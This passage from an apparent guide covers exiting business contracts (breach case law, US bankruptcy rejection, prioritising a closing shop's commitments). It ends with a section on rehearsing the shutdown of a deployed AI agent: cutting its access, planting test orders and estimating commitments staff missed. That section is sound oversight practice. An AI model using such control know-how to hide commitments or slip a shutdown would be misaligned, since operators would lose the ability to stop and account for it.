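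Once the operator has decided to break the contract, this is a strong reason to tell the seller promptly and clearly that it will not take the goods. If the café chain tells the roaster on Thursday that it will not take the extra coffee, he generally can't roast it on Friday and charge the full price. An email saying that the chain is "looking into" the order might not prevent him from doing so.

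English law can be less favourable to the buyer. In *White and Carter v McGregor* (1962), a Scottish case that English courts follow, a garage's sales manager signed a three-year advertising contract and the garage tried to cancel it the same day. The advertising company displayed the advertisements anyway and recovered the full price. Later courts limited the ruling to sellers who can perform without the buyer's cooperation and have a legitimate reason for going ahead. The roaster could roast the coffee alone, but he would struggle to show a legitimate reason if he could easily sell his beans to someone else.

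The rules for leases vary even within the United States. A Texas landlord has to try to find a new tenant when a business abandons its premises. New York's highest court held in *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole* (1995) that a commercial landlord doesn't have to, so the landlord can leave the premises empty and claim the rent. A tenant who plans to leave should therefore look for a replacement herself.

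### When the business can't pay

A US business that can't afford any of these choices may be able to reject contracts in bankruptcy. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a reorganising business, with court approval, keep or reject a lease or a contract that both sides still have to perform. The law treats rejection as a breach just before the bankruptcy filing, so the other party can claim damages but usually has to share the available money with the other unsecured creditors.

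If the shop rejected its lease, the landlord might claim the $72,000 cost of finding a new tenant. If unsecured creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord would get $14,400. The code also limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of what remains of the lease, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. The shop's limit would be $96,000, which would not affect a $72,000 claim but would reduce the claim if nobody wanted the premises and the landlord claimed all $240,000.

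Bankruptcy is still a last resort. Lawyers' fees could exceed what a small shop saves, and suppliers may stop offering credit. If the owner personally guaranteed the lease, the landlord can usually still claim from her. Rejecting a contract also doesn't reverse what has already happened under it. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that rejection has the same effect as a breach, so a company licensed to use a trademark could keep using it after the trademark's owner rejected the contract.

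### Start with the contract that gets worse fastest

Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop has decided to close. The lease has the highest exit cost, but that doesn't make it the most urgent. For contracts with regular payments, she can calculate what a month's delay would cost:

cost of waiting = payment for the month − fall in the exit cost − value of what she receives

For the lease, this gives the $7,000 a month calculated earlier. For the pans, she would pay $5,000, but the cancellation fee would fall by $2,000. If she could resell the month's pans for $2,500, waiting would cost her $500. Waiting on the software would cost her $250 because its cancellation fee doesn't change.

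The hedge needs a different estimate because the euro can easily move half a cent in a day, which would change the exit cost by $1,000 in either direction. The unanswered $6,000 shelving offer costs nothing to withdraw until the seller accepts it.

| Order | Commitment | Exit cost today | Cost of waiting a day | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer for shelving | $0 | Up to $6,000, less any resale, if the seller accepts | Withdraw the offer |
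| 2 | Currency hedge | $10,000 | About zero on average, but easily $1,000 on a bad day | Ask the bank to close it |
| 3 | Lease | $72,000 | About $230 | Call a letting agent |
| 4 | Pan contract | $24,000 | About $17 on average | Offer a settlement, then cancel |
| 5 | Software | $500 | About $8 | Send the cancellation |

The daily averages can hide a deadline. If the supplier is about to send the next pans, waiting until tomorrow would cost the full $500, so the owner should deal with the pans before the lease. She should also consider related contracts together. If she keeps the shop open and continues importing, closing the hedge would leave her exposed to a rise in the euro.

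She can finish the first two jobs with an email and a phone call, then ring the letting agent the same day.

### Rehearse the stop

Someone judging whether a deployment is safe can ask the operator to stop the agent on an ordinary working day as a drill. Staff hand over its duties, cut its access, and list its commitments with the cost of leaving each one, but they don't cancel any contracts. The drill can reveal a forgotten password or a supplier account that nobody knew the agent had. A written plan would be easier to check but wouldn't reveal these problems.

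To find out what staff miss, the reviewer can plant test commitments beforehand. For example, a cooperative supplier could accept five small orders from the agent, with a written agreement that none of them is binding. The staff know about the test but not about these orders. The results for the shop might be:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time until the agent could no longer send or sign anything | 12 minutes |
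| Time to a complete list | 2 working days |
| Exit cost found | $118,000, compared with $106,500 in the register |
| Test commitments missed | 1 of 5 |
| Duties with no replacement | 1 |

The reviewer can also estimate how many real commitments are missing by having two people make separate lists. Suppose one searches the agent's messages and finds 20 commitments, while the other uses bank statements and suppliers' replies and finds 18. Fifteen appear on both lists, so together they have found 23. The first person found 15 of the second person's 18, or five-sixths. If she found the same share of all the commitments, the total is:

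20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24

So about one commitment is probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same kind of commitment, such as one the agent made by phone and hasn't paid for yet.

The time it takes to complete the list also shows whether the operator's cancellation windows are long enough. The café chain's nine-day refund period allowed for a weekly check and two days to react. If a rehearsal showed that the chain needed two days to complete the list and another day to send the cancellations, it would need a ten-day refund period.

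Once a year, the interval the US market access rule sets for reviews, is a reasonable minimum for these rehearsals, and the operator should also repeat them after changing the agent's model or giving it a new account. If the operator refuses because the business can't manage without the agent for a day, the reviewer should ask which of the agent's duties have no backup and treat each missing backup as a fault to fix before the agent signs anything else.
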